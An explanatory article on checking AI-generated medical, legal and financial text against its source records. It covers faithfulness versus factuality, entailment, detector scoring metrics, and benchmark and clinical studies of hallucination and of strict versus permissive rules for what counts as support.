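# Detecting statements unsupported by source records in specialised AI-generated text

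## What it means to check a generated text against its source

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft hospital summaries, answer questions about case law and condense company filings. Each text should be based on particular documents, such as one patient's chart, one court's decision or one year's filing. These documents are the text's source record. Checking the text means deciding, for each statement, whether the source record establishes it. A statement that the record does not establish is unsupported, and a system that marks such statements is a detector. Researchers call agreement between a text and its source record faithfulness. They often call a failure of faithfulness a "hallucination", though that word now also covers several other kinds of error.

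In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested how well models summarise reports on mechanical thrombectomy, an emergency stroke treatment in which a doctor threads a catheter into a blocked brain artery and pulls out the clot. The doctor's report has a long section of findings and a short "impression" that sums them up: the artery, the side of the head, the number of passes with the catheter, and any complications. The researchers used 1,900 German reports to fine-tune seven open-source models, that is, to train existing models further on examples of the task. For another 100 reports, the models received only the findings and had to write the impression. The researchers scored all seven models on how closely their wording matched the doctors' own impressions. A radiology resident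 then compared the summaries from the four best scorers with the findings, and took doubtful cases to a senior neuroradiologist.

Each of the four models hallucinated in 23 to 25 of its 100 summaries. The most common errors were naming the wrong side of the head (44.74% of all hallucinations) and inventing arteries or artery segments (30.70%). One model described the pericallosal artery and the "A1 segment", both parts of the artery that supplies the inner front of the brain, in a case whose findings mention neither. A model also reported a successful procedure as unsuccessful. If anything, the hallucination rate understates the errors. Only 59 to 64% of the reopened arteries that the models named were completely correct, under strict marking that gave no credit for partly correct answers.

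The wording scores revealed little of this. Most of the models scored almost the same on them, which is unsurprising because a summary with "left" in place of "right" shares nearly every word with a correct one. Finding that error requires comparing the statement with the corresponding line in the findings.

All seven models were small, with one to nine billion parameters, and dated from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. Hospitals still have reasons to use small models. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, point to data protection rules, which favour models a hospital can run on its own machines.

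A specialised language model, which is a general model that developers have adapted to one field, can still hallucinate. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ways to adapt a model to medicine: training it on medical texts, training it on example instructions with good answers, and letting it look things up. BioMistral, one of the four models in the Charité study, is Mistral, a general model, with further training on biomedical articles. It had the best wording scores in the study but hallucinated in 25 out of 100 summaries.

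Text from a medical model still needs to be checked against its source, because knowing more medicine is a different skill from keeping to a given chart. Extra training can add knowledge. When Doll and colleagues trained a later Mistral model on German medical web pages, its average on four medical tests rose from about 50% to 56%. But in some comparisons, medical models did worse than general ones. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that on tests built to provoke hallucinations, the median rate of hallucination-free output was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones, although the two groups had similar accuracy otherwise. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically tuned model did worse on medical jargon than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it.

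### A toy patient record

Take an invented chart of five lines:

- Man, 67, chest pain on arrival, 3 March
- History: hypertension, type 2 diabetes
- Allergy: penicillin
- Discharge medication: aspirin 75 mg once daily, metformin 500 mg twice daily
- Follow-up: cardiology clinic in six weeks

A model summarises the chart, and its summary includes these sentences:

| Generated sentence | Relevant part of the record | Verdict |
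|---|---|---|
| He has high blood pressure. | "History: hypertension" | Supported |
| He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily. | "aspirin 75 mg once daily" | Contradicted |
| He had an appendectomy in 2009. | None | Not addressed |

The record supports the blood-pressure sentence even though the wording differs, because "hypertension" means high blood pressure. It contradicts the aspirin sentence, since the two doses cannot both be right. The record does not mention an appendectomy. The aspirin and appendectomy sentences are both unsupported, but the man may still have had the operation, so "unsupported" does not mean "false".

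Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the same distinctions in logical notation. Let R be the reference material and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts it. The aspirin dose is a case of R ⊨ ¬c. For the appendectomy neither relation holds, so all one can write is R ⊭ c, "R does not support c", which is a weaker statement than contradiction. A strict test of faithfulness for a whole answer *a* is then:

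y(a, R) = 1 if R ⊭ c for at least one claim c in *a*, and 0 otherwise,

where 1 stands for a hallucination. One wrong dose is enough to fail an otherwise perfect summary. A doctor who has to correct the summary needs to know which sentence failed, and that is a good reason to keep the verdicts on single claims as well.

### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination

Much of the literature sorts unsupported statements into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, two older labels whose meaning has shifted. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied them to one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, based on where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. One intrinsic example is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London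 mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but does not confirm that Khan had held it. So a claim can be intrinsic in this first sense without contradicting the source.

Two years later, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) classed a hallucination as intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Its example is an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic, because the article doesn't mention that subject. Under these definitions, which Valjakka and colleagues treat as standard, the aspirin sentence is intrinsic and the appendectomy is extrinsic.

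*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, later redefined "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" for models that often answer without a source document. It used "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for content inconsistent with the input, including statements that the input merely fails to support. The invented appendectomy fits both definitions. Readers who see an "extrinsic hallucination rate" in a paper therefore have to check whose definition it follows, so "contradicted" and "not addressed" are safer terms.

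The word "hallucination" has no consensus definition either, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), though in early usage it meant unfaithfulness to a given source. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed 21 sources, only five of them empirical, and noted that loose use of the term makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are.

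### Entailment

Language researchers have long studied whether one text supports another, a relation they call textual entailment. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes a competition for systems that detect it. Under the paper's definition, one text entails another if a person with ordinary language skills and background knowledge would infer from the first that the second is most likely true, so certainty is not required. The relation runs one way, so "type 2 diabetes" entails "diabetes" but not the reverse. The whole of the second text must also follow from the first, so a record that supports only the first half of "He takes metformin and had an appendectomy" does not entail the sentence.

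The competition's examples show that a statement can be close to what a text says and still not follow from it. In one text, an Italian digital rights group asks the government to investigate Sony, which does not entail that the government is investigating Sony. Most of the competition used only yes or no answers, but a pilot task added "unknown" to distinguish statements the text contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts.

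Romanov and Shivade (2018) applied the three-way verdict to medicine in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*. They gave clinicians sentences from real patient notes and asked them to write, for each, one statement that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Patient has type II diabetes", their instructions gave these examples: the patient has a chronic condition (entailment), the patient has hypertension (neutral), and the patient has normal insulin levels without medication (contradiction). These labels correspond to supported, not addressed and contradicted.

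In a pilot, a second clinician labelled the pairs that the first had written. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mostly over whether a statement was "definitely true" or "maybe true", because one clinician would think of what generally holds and the other of exceptions. In a faithfulness check, these labels correspond to "supported" and "not addressed", so even experts will sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a statement.

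### From text to verdict

The toy record is short and someone has already picked it out. Many systems instead assemble a new record for each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version. The software cuts a collection of documents into segments and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then converts the question into a vector too and fetches the segments with the most similar vectors. The language model writes an answer from the question and the fetched segments. Those segments are the source record for the answer, so an answer can be faithful to its record but still useless if the search fetched the wrong segments.

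A detector usually begins by splitting the generated text into atomic claims, short sentences that each assert one thing. "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily and had an appendectomy in 2009" becomes two claims. The detector then searches the record for evidence on each claim, which is easy when the record has five lines and hard when it is a real chart. It judges the claim against that evidence and reports the verdict, ideally next to the line the verdict is based on. An error in an early step can make the verdict wrong even if the later steps work correctly. For instance, if the search misses the medication line, even a flawless judgement step will label the aspirin dose "not addressed" when the correct label is "contradicted".

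These checks start from what the model wrote, so they can't detect what it left out. A summary of the toy chart that omitted the penicillin allergy could pass with every claim supported and still lead to a dangerous prescription. Finding omissions requires checking in the other direction, from the record to the text. Omissions were common in the Charité study. Of the 100 test reports, 53 contained relevant additional information, such as a complication, but only 13 to 20 of the 53 summaries mentioned it, depending on the model. In one case, the patient had a bleed during the procedure that stopped by itself. None of the models mentioned the bleed, and their summaries stated that there had been no complication. A faithfulness check would miss the omission but could catch the claim that there was no complication, because it contradicts the findings.

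### Scores for detectors

Suppose experts have judged 20 of 100 generated statements to be unsupported and the other 80 to be supported. A detector marks 25 of the 100 as unsupported. Of these, 15 are unsupported and 10 are false alarms.

Recall is the share of the unsupported statements that the detector found, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its marks that were right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. A detector can raise its recall by marking more statements, but this usually lowers its precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

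The right balance between precision and recall depends on the task. Doll and colleagues built a classifier to pick out German medical web pages for training, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.8. Nearly everything it kept was medical. It missed a fifth of the medical pages, but that hardly matters when the web has millions more. It would matter much more if a detector missed a fifth of the wrong doses in discharge summaries.

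Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when most statements are supported. The detector in the example gets 85 of 100 right, but one that never marked a statement as unsupported would get 80. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share right among unsupported statements and the share right among supported ones. The detector is right on 15 of the 20 unsupported statements (75%) and 70 of the 80 supported ones (87.5%), so its balanced accuracy is 81.25%. The detector that marks nothing gets 0% and 100%, which average to 50%.

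Many detectors give each statement a score and let the user choose a threshold above which a statement counts as unsupported. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises such a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported statement scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two unsupported statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two supported ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the unsupported statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. A hospital using the detector still has to choose a threshold, which determines how many false alarms its doctors get for each error caught.

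## Why an unsupported statement is not the same as a false one

A detector that compares a summary with a chart cannot check whether the chart is right. The man in the toy record may have had an appendectomy in 2009 although his chart doesn't mention one, and any line of the chart may be wrong. A statement can therefore be supported and true, supported and false, unsupported and true, or unsupported and false.

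For examples of all four, suppose the man is not allergic to penicillin, but years ago a nurse entered another patient's allergy in his chart, and doctors have copied it forward ever since. Suppose also that a company's annual filing reports revenue of $40 million and a profit of $3 million, but the profit figure is wrong because the accountants overlooked some costs.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
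| Supported | "He has high blood pressure." "Revenue was $40 million." | "He is allergic to penicillin." "Profit was $3 million." |
| Unsupported | "Metformin lowers blood sugar." "The company's main rival went bankrupt that year." | "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily." "Revenue was $60 million." |

The rows show the result of a faithfulness test, and the columns show the result of a factuality test. The two tests give the same result for the blood pressure and the wrong aspirin dose, but different results for the penicillin allergy and the effect of metformin.

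An AI-generated summary may say that metformin lowers blood sugar when the patient's chart lists only the drug and its dose. That statement is true and harmless, but it is unsupported unless the checker counts a doctor's ordinary inferences as support. A true guess about the patient is more troubling. If a model adds "He smokes" because many men with chest pain do, and this man happens to smoke, his doctor will assume that the information came from the chart. The same guess will be wrong for another patient. In law, a summary of a court decision might add that a higher court later overturned it. A lawyer would want to know that, but cannot cite the original decision as proof.

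In the penicillin example, the chart itself is wrong. A faithfulness detector should still pass the sentence, because the chart lists the allergy. Ten later notes may repeat the allergy, but they all come from one mistaken entry, and a generated summary only repeats it again. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the chart, such as the patient's own account or an allergy test, just as an auditor needs the company's invoices to find the missing costs.

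### What each test needs

A faithfulness test needs a fixed source record. If someone adds "appendectomy, 2009" to the toy chart, the appendectomy sentence changes from unsupported to supported, although the man's past has not changed. A factuality test needs an answer key or open evidence, such as reference books and the web. Few facts about a private patient appear in either, which is one reason to test clinical summaries for faithfulness first.

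Researchers at Google have built tests of both kinds. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding with 1,719 requests, each paired with a document from fields that include medicine, law and finance. The model must use only the document, even where its own knowledge conflicts with it. Language models judge each response and fail it if it contains even one ungrounded claim. They also fail responses that are too vague to answer the request, since a model could otherwise score well by writing that a company "faced challenges" without saying what they were.

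*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes an updated version of this test alongside a test of recall. The recall test has 2,104 questions with short answers, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, and the models answer without a document or a search tool. Each question had to have a single, stable answer that Wikipedia confirms, and three people checked each question and its answer.

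| Model | Grounding in a supplied document (%) | Recall without a source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

These scores date from December 2025, and newer models have since overtaken those in the table, but the ranking matters less here than how loosely the two scores are related. OpenAI's o3 recalled far more facts than Gemini 2.5 Flash but passed the grounding test about half as often. Across all 15 models in the paper, the correlation between the two scores works out to about 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

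The grounding scores depend on imperfect judges. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that GPT-5 wrongly passed 22 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 69 of the 252 grounded ones, while Gemini wrongly passed 35 and wrongly failed 42. Gemini was also judging some of its own responses, and models tend to favour their own outputs. Differences of a few points therefore mean little. But Claude 4.5 Opus, which was not a judge, also did much better at grounding than at recall, so self-favouring judges can't fully explain that gap.

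The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs another recall test, AA-Omniscience, which covers a broad range of topics. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the test's "hallucination rate" measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on this test but a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The hallucination rate can also change a lot while knowledge changes little. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The lowest rate on the firm's list that month was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B,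 a very small model that declined almost every question it could not answer correctly.

None of these figures predicts how often a model will misreport a chart. AA-Omniscience provides no source record, so its "hallucinations" are wrong answers from memory. A model that guesses too readily on this benchmark may still copy a dose correctly from a record.

### Documents that contradict common knowledge

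In most test documents, the supported answer is also the true one, so a model can pass by remembering the answer without reading the document. To prevent this, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science and had a language model write a document for each that argues for a wrong answer. For example, the document for a question about why a tree branch floats on water describes wood as magnetic, so the faithful answer is "Wood is magnetic" and the factual answer is "Wood is buoyant". The researchers told the models to use only the information in the document.

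Without any document, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the false documents, it gave the supported answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the task was not hard. Bang and colleagues describe the typical failure as a return to common knowledge. The model gives a true answer that the document doesn't support instead of the false one that it does, and that true answer would be marked correct on a factuality test.

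FaithEval has two other parts. The first has 2,400 questions whose documents are on the right subject but lack the answer, so the model should reply "unknown". Phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, scored 75.8% with the original documents and 7.4% after the researchers removed the evidence. The second part has 1,500 questions whose documents disagree, for instance about the tiger's name in *Life of Pi*, so the model should report the conflict. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a newer language model, uses only these two parts and notes that both match situations in legal practice, where case materials can be incomplete or contradictory.

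The FaithEval models all date from September 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems. More recent evidence points to the opposite failure. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used questions that compare medical treatments, with randomised trials as the evidence, and replaced the treatments in both with substitutes ranging from unknown words to toxic substances. The leading models it tested overwhelmingly accepted the altered trials and answered confidently, without a warning.

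Accepting the trials is correct under a strict faithfulness test. Mo and colleagues argue that the models put too much weight on faithfulness and too little on safety. It is hard to say why the two experiments had such different results. Newer models may follow documents more closely, or a clinical trial may be more persuasive than an essay on magnetic wood. Either way, a model can score high on faithfulness while repeating errors from a bad source record.

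### True details that the source lacks

Early work on summarisation commonly treated unsupported details as mistakes. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, tested that assumption on 800 summaries of BBC news articles, all generated by BART, a language model of the time. They extracted 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details from the summaries. Annotators compared each detail with the article and, if the article did not support it, looked for evidence in sources such as Wikipedia and Google.

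The articles supported 1,921 of the details. Another 55 misused something from the article, such as a number that belonged to a different event. The other 862 came from outside the article, and 441 of those (51%) were true. In one example, an article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The real share may be higher than 51%, because the annotators marked a detail as non-factual if they found nothing about it online.

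The study also shows that the article is nearly enough to judge whether a detail is supported, but judging whether it is true takes knowledge from elsewhere. A simple check for whether the detail appears in the article could tell supported from unsupported details with 92.93% accuracy. The researchers' own classifier, which also used the probabilities that language models gave each detail, did hardly better, at 93.09%. In separating true details from false ones, however, the simple check reached 81.25% and the classifier 90.95%.

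Maynez and colleagues argued that hallucinations were acceptable if they improved a summary and agreed with the document and background knowledge, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Their position is reasonable for news, since Juncker's title helps the reader and is easy to check. It works poorly for patient charts, because a model can learn a politician's title from its training data but has normally had no chance to learn a private patient's history. The 51% from news summaries is therefore no reason to expect half of the invented details in a discharge summary to be true.

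A tester can also detect answers that come from memory by changing the record. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that pairs the same question with two documents, one with the key information and one without it. A faithful model answers in the first case and declines in the second. If the model gives the correct answer both times, the second answer probably came from memory, though a plain accuracy score would count it as a success.

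### Correct answers without evidence

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, measured correctness and support on the same medical answers. They used 97 clinical trials from a Cochrane review, a systematic review of medical evidence. Human reviewers had already judged each trial's risk of bias, including whether the researchers had properly concealed who would get which treatment. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 answered the same questions from the trial reports and explained their answers. The human judgements served as the answer key.

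To check whether the reports supported the model's answers, the researchers cut each report into overlapping passages of 1,400 characters. A keyword search then fetched the five passages that best matched the question, the model's answer and its explanation. GPT-5, as the judge, labelled each answer as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and quoted the text it based the label on.

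GPT-5's answers pointed in the same direction as the reviewers' 89.5% of the time, but the judge found support for only 65.5% of them. The gap was widest for the overall risk of bias, where GPT-5 agreed with the reviewers on every trial but the judge found support for about 63% of its answers. A test of accuracy alone would have scored those answers at 100%.

Part of that gap probably comes from the method. Support rates rose when the judge received three passages instead of one, and rose again with five, so even five may miss some of the evidence. "No information" is also a permitted answer, and no single passage can prove that something is missing from the report. The share of answers with no support in the full report may therefore be lower than a third.

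In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) also scored support and factuality separately for answers based on web searches. They studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations donated by 613 people and 1,000 prompts that the researchers sent to the models. They split the answers into atomic claims and looked for support in the citation right after each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and then in pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

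At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14 to 53% had support only in uncited pages, depending on the system and setting. A reader who follows the citations would call those claims unsupported, even though a developer could find support for them using the full search log. Anyone who reports a faithfulness rate for such a system therefore has to specify which pages count as the record.

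Supported claims were also more likely to be true. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the citation next to them averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factuality, against 2.84 for claims with no support. Lack of support is therefore a warning sign, but even supported claims scored well short of full marks. The factuality scores are weaker evidence than the support verdicts. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the automated support verdicts, but on the study's ratings of answer quality, which include factuality, humans and the automated judge came within one point of each other only 67 to 77% of the time.

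### Judges that know the field

A language-model judge was also trained on text about metformin. When it checks the sentence "Metformin lowers blood sugar" against the toy chart, the correct label is "not addressed". But the judge may output "supported", because the sentence fits its training and nothing in the chart contradicts it. A human expert can make the same mistake.

The FaithEval results make this worry realistic, because the models often answered from memory when told not to, and a judge is the same kind of model under similar instructions. Judges can be too lenient. When Jacovi and colleagues had three models give a single verdict on each whole response, the models passed 73 to 95% of the ungrounded responses. With the best prompt for each model, they still passed 32 to 56%. We can't tell from these figures how many of the passed claims were true, so we can't conclude that background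 knowledge was the cause.

One safeguard is to make the judge quote the line it relies on, as Liang and colleagues did. Another would be to use the paired documents from *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* and run the judge twice, once with the relevant line and once without it. If the verdict is still "supported" without the line, the judge was probably not using it.

Background knowledge can also make a judge too strict. Suppose a typing error in the chart changes metformin 500 mg to 5,000 mg, and the summary repeats it. The chart supports the sentence, so a judge that marks it as unsupported has raised a false alarm, although the patient's doctor would still want the warning. A detector that reports "matches the chart, but the dose looks wrong" gives the doctor more information than a single verdict could.

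### Choosing a test

Faithfulness alone is enough when the reader wants to know what a document contains. A lawyer who asks what a court decided needs the court's reasoning, including any mistakes in it. Factuality alone is the right test when there is no source record, as when someone asks a chatbot how metformin works. Detectors that run without the source can at best help check factuality.

A discharge summary needs to be checked for both faithfulness to the chart and factual accuracy, because the next doctor will rely on it to treat the patient. The faithfulness check can come first, since the chart is at hand. If the chart contradicts a statement, someone should correct the statement or find out whether the chart is wrong. If the chart doesn't address the statement, someone should find a source for it or delete it. Supported statements that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as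 allergies and doses, should still be checked with the patient or against another independent source. A legal memo that relies on a decision also needs an independent check, because a higher court may have overturned that decision.

Careful wording can remove some of the conflict. "The chart lists a penicillin allergy" is supported and true, even though the man has no allergy. Likewise, a model given one of Mo and colleagues' altered trials could report its result and add that the substance is toxic. The warning might fail a strict faithfulness test, but doctors would want the model to include it.

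## How much inference from the record counts as support

Checking "He has high blood pressure" against a chart that lists "hypertension" takes a little medical knowledge. Other statements require more inference. If a chart lists metformin but never names a disease, most doctors would guess that the patient has diabetes, because the drug is mainly used to treat it. Every detector needs a rule for statements that an expert would infer but the record does not contain, because otherwise the verdict depends on what the judge happens to accept.

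Some inference is unavoidable. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) gives the example of a source that reads "The cat sat on the mat". Answering "yes" when a user asks whether an animal sat on the mat assumes that a cat is an animal. Sarkar and colleagues also asked four commercial systems for the revenue of an invented company whose report gives "total revenue" of $847.2 million. All four answers had support, but one called the figure just "revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. If the user asks whether the company is doing well, no single line of the report gives the answer.

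A strict rule accepts only what the record states. A permissive rule also accepts what an expert would reasonably infer from it.

### The strict rule in AgenticSum

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) writes clinical summaries and then corrects them. It selects the sentences of a patient's note that seem most important, drafts a summary from them, checks each sentence of the draft and rewrites the ones that fail. It repeats the checking and rewriting until the results settle or it reaches a fixed limit. The check combines signals from inside the model with a prompt that has a language model judge whether the note entails the summary.

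The prompt counts a statement as entailed only if the note states the information explicitly and unambiguously. Anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge is "Not Entailed". The instructions include "DO NOT use clinical knowledge, reasoning, or common sense". The judge also must not accept a statement because it is plausible or typical, or guess what the note's author meant. In the prompt's example, "history of diabetes" is "Not Entailed" because the document doesn't mention diabetes explicitly.

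This rule is meant to stop the judge from approving whatever sounds right, but it is much stricter than the usual definition of entailment, which allows background knowledge. Taken literally, it doesn't even allow "high blood pressure" as a paraphrase of "hypertension".

The paper's examples show how hard the rule is to follow. In one, the note says the patient was well until ten days ago, "when he began" to have headaches, and the summary calls him a "10-year-old male". The detector correctly flags the age, but it also reports that the note doesn't specify the patient's gender, despite the word "he". In another example, the system removes an unsupported doctor's name, and the corrected summary says the patient is having electroconvulsive therapy "under medical supervision". The printed note doesn't mention supervision, and although a reader would assume it, the prompt forbids such assumptions.

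For the human evaluation, 23 people each read three clinical notes. For each note, they compared an ordinary model's draft summary with AgenticSum's version. They chose the one with more hallucinated content and rated how severe the hallucination was in each, from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

| Clinical note | Raters who found more hallucination in the draft | Mean severity, draft | Mean severity, AgenticSum |
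|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 21 of 23 | 3.74 | 1.91 |
| Heart and lung | 18 of 23 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Cancer | 20 of 23 | 4.13 | 1.96 |

The raters clearly saw less invented material in AgenticSum's versions. However, there were only three pairs of summaries, and all three original drafts contained hallucinations. Few of the raters had medical training. Four held a basic medical degree, and another four held doctorates, which may not have been in medicine. The survey also did not compare the strict rule with a looser one. The raters judged unsupported content, so the survey can't show whether the system also removed sound clinical inferences.

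### The case for inference in visit notes

Doctors often record a visit as a SOAP note, which has four parts: what the patient reports (Subjective), what the doctor finds (Objective), the likely diagnosis (Assessment) and the next steps (Plan). Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that a strict rule about support doesn't suit these notes, because writing one means interpreting the conversation. For example, a patient describes burning pain after meals and daily ibuprofen use. The doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The note is still expected to include an assessment, and "peptic ulcer disease" is a reasonable one.

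The researchers, who work at the medical software company Augnito, collected 100 anonymised consultations and had a language model write a SOAP note for each. A language-model judge then checked the notes under two sets of instructions. Under the strict instructions, the judge marked every claim not directly stated in the conversation. Under the permissive ones, it accepted paraphrases, medical equivalents and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and marked only claims that had no basis in the conversation or contradicted it.

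| Kind of claim | In the conversation | Claim | Strict verdict | Permissive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | Penicillin caused a rash | Penicillin allergy, rash | Supported | Supported |
| Paraphrase | Pain "after I eat" | Postprandial pain | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Equivalent drug name | Zestril | Lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Clinical inference | Burning pain, daily ibuprofen, ulcer test | Peptic ulcer disease | Hallucinated | Supported |
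| Speculation | Nothing relevant | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Contradiction | Penicillin is the only known allergy | Sulfonamide allergy | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the strict instructions, 9.1% under the permissive ones, and 10.4% according to human annotators. So even if the strict judge flagged everything the humans marked, about 70% of its flags were false alarms by the humans' standard.

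The looser rule may not explain all of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1%. The permissive judge also received entries from medical reference sources, such as the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, and was told to look for evidence in all four parts of the note. These additions probably prevented some errors that had little to do with inference, such as the strict judge's failure to connect the penicillin allergy in one part of a note with the plan to avoid penicillin in another. The similar averages for the permissive judge and the humans are also weak evidence of agreement, since the two could have marked different claims. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed on individual claims.

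The permissive judge was also sometimes too lenient. It accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed conversation includes no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentioned a referral. Accepting this plan is harder to defend than accepting an inferred diagnosis, because a plan records a doctor's decision and a guideline can't show that this doctor made it. The researchers are inconsistent on this point. They instruct the judge to mark any test that nobody mentioned, but they criticise the strict judge for marking a blood-sugar test that guidelines would recommend.

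The same printed note contains a less obvious error. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". One pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he averaged a pack a day, and the doctor never asked how much he smoked. A permissive judge could easily mistake this for a translation into medical language.

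### Both rules applied to legal answers

Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, looked more closely at which claims a fairly strict judge marks as unsupported. Their benchmark has 532 questions about Canadian law, with reference answers that law students and a paralegal prepared from court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 9B answered the questions in two settings, one with passages that the annotators had chosen from the decisions and the other with passages that a search system had retrieved. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then split the answers into atomic claims and accepted only those that followed directly from the passages.

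The share of claims that failed ranged across settings from 20.2% (Gemma with the annotators' decisions) to 29.0% (Qwen with the search results).

The researchers then examined 25 of Gemma's failed claims from the setting with the annotators' decisions. About 42% were valid statements of context or conclusions, and 58% were real errors. They also examined 25 of Gemini's failed claims from the setting with search results. About 60% were acceptable, mostly syntheses worded too differently from the original text, and 40% were real errors.

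Many of the false alarms arose because the judge's instructions didn't match the prompt for the answers. That prompt required an introduction that restated the question and a conclusion that drew the evidence together, and it allowed "very general legal knowledge". The judge's instructions made no exceptions for these. The judge marked as unsupported a sentence saying that the question concerned a part-time employee who quit after losing hours, because no court decision contained that information. A developer could avoid that false alarm without a permissive rule by excluding sentences about the question from the check.

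A judge that accepts reasonable inferences might miss these three real errors, because each could pass for a reasonable reading of the source. One answer presented a minority opinion in *Vavilov*, a well-known Canadian case, as binding law. Another changed "shall not" to "may not". A third applied the test for litigation privilege, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, to solicitor-client privilege, which protects legal advice.

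Zhao and colleagues' own classification also depended on how much inference they would accept. One passage gave an estate's executor or administrator the power to bring legal actions for the estate, and the answer's conclusion was that nobody else had that power. They counted this as an error because it relied on outside knowledge, though another lawyer might call it ordinary legal reasoning.

From these results, the researchers estimate that between 8% and 29% of claims are hallucinations. The 8% comes from multiplying the lowest failure rate, about 20%, by the smaller share of real errors, about 40%. The 29% is Qwen's entire failure rate, which assumes that every failed claim is a real error.

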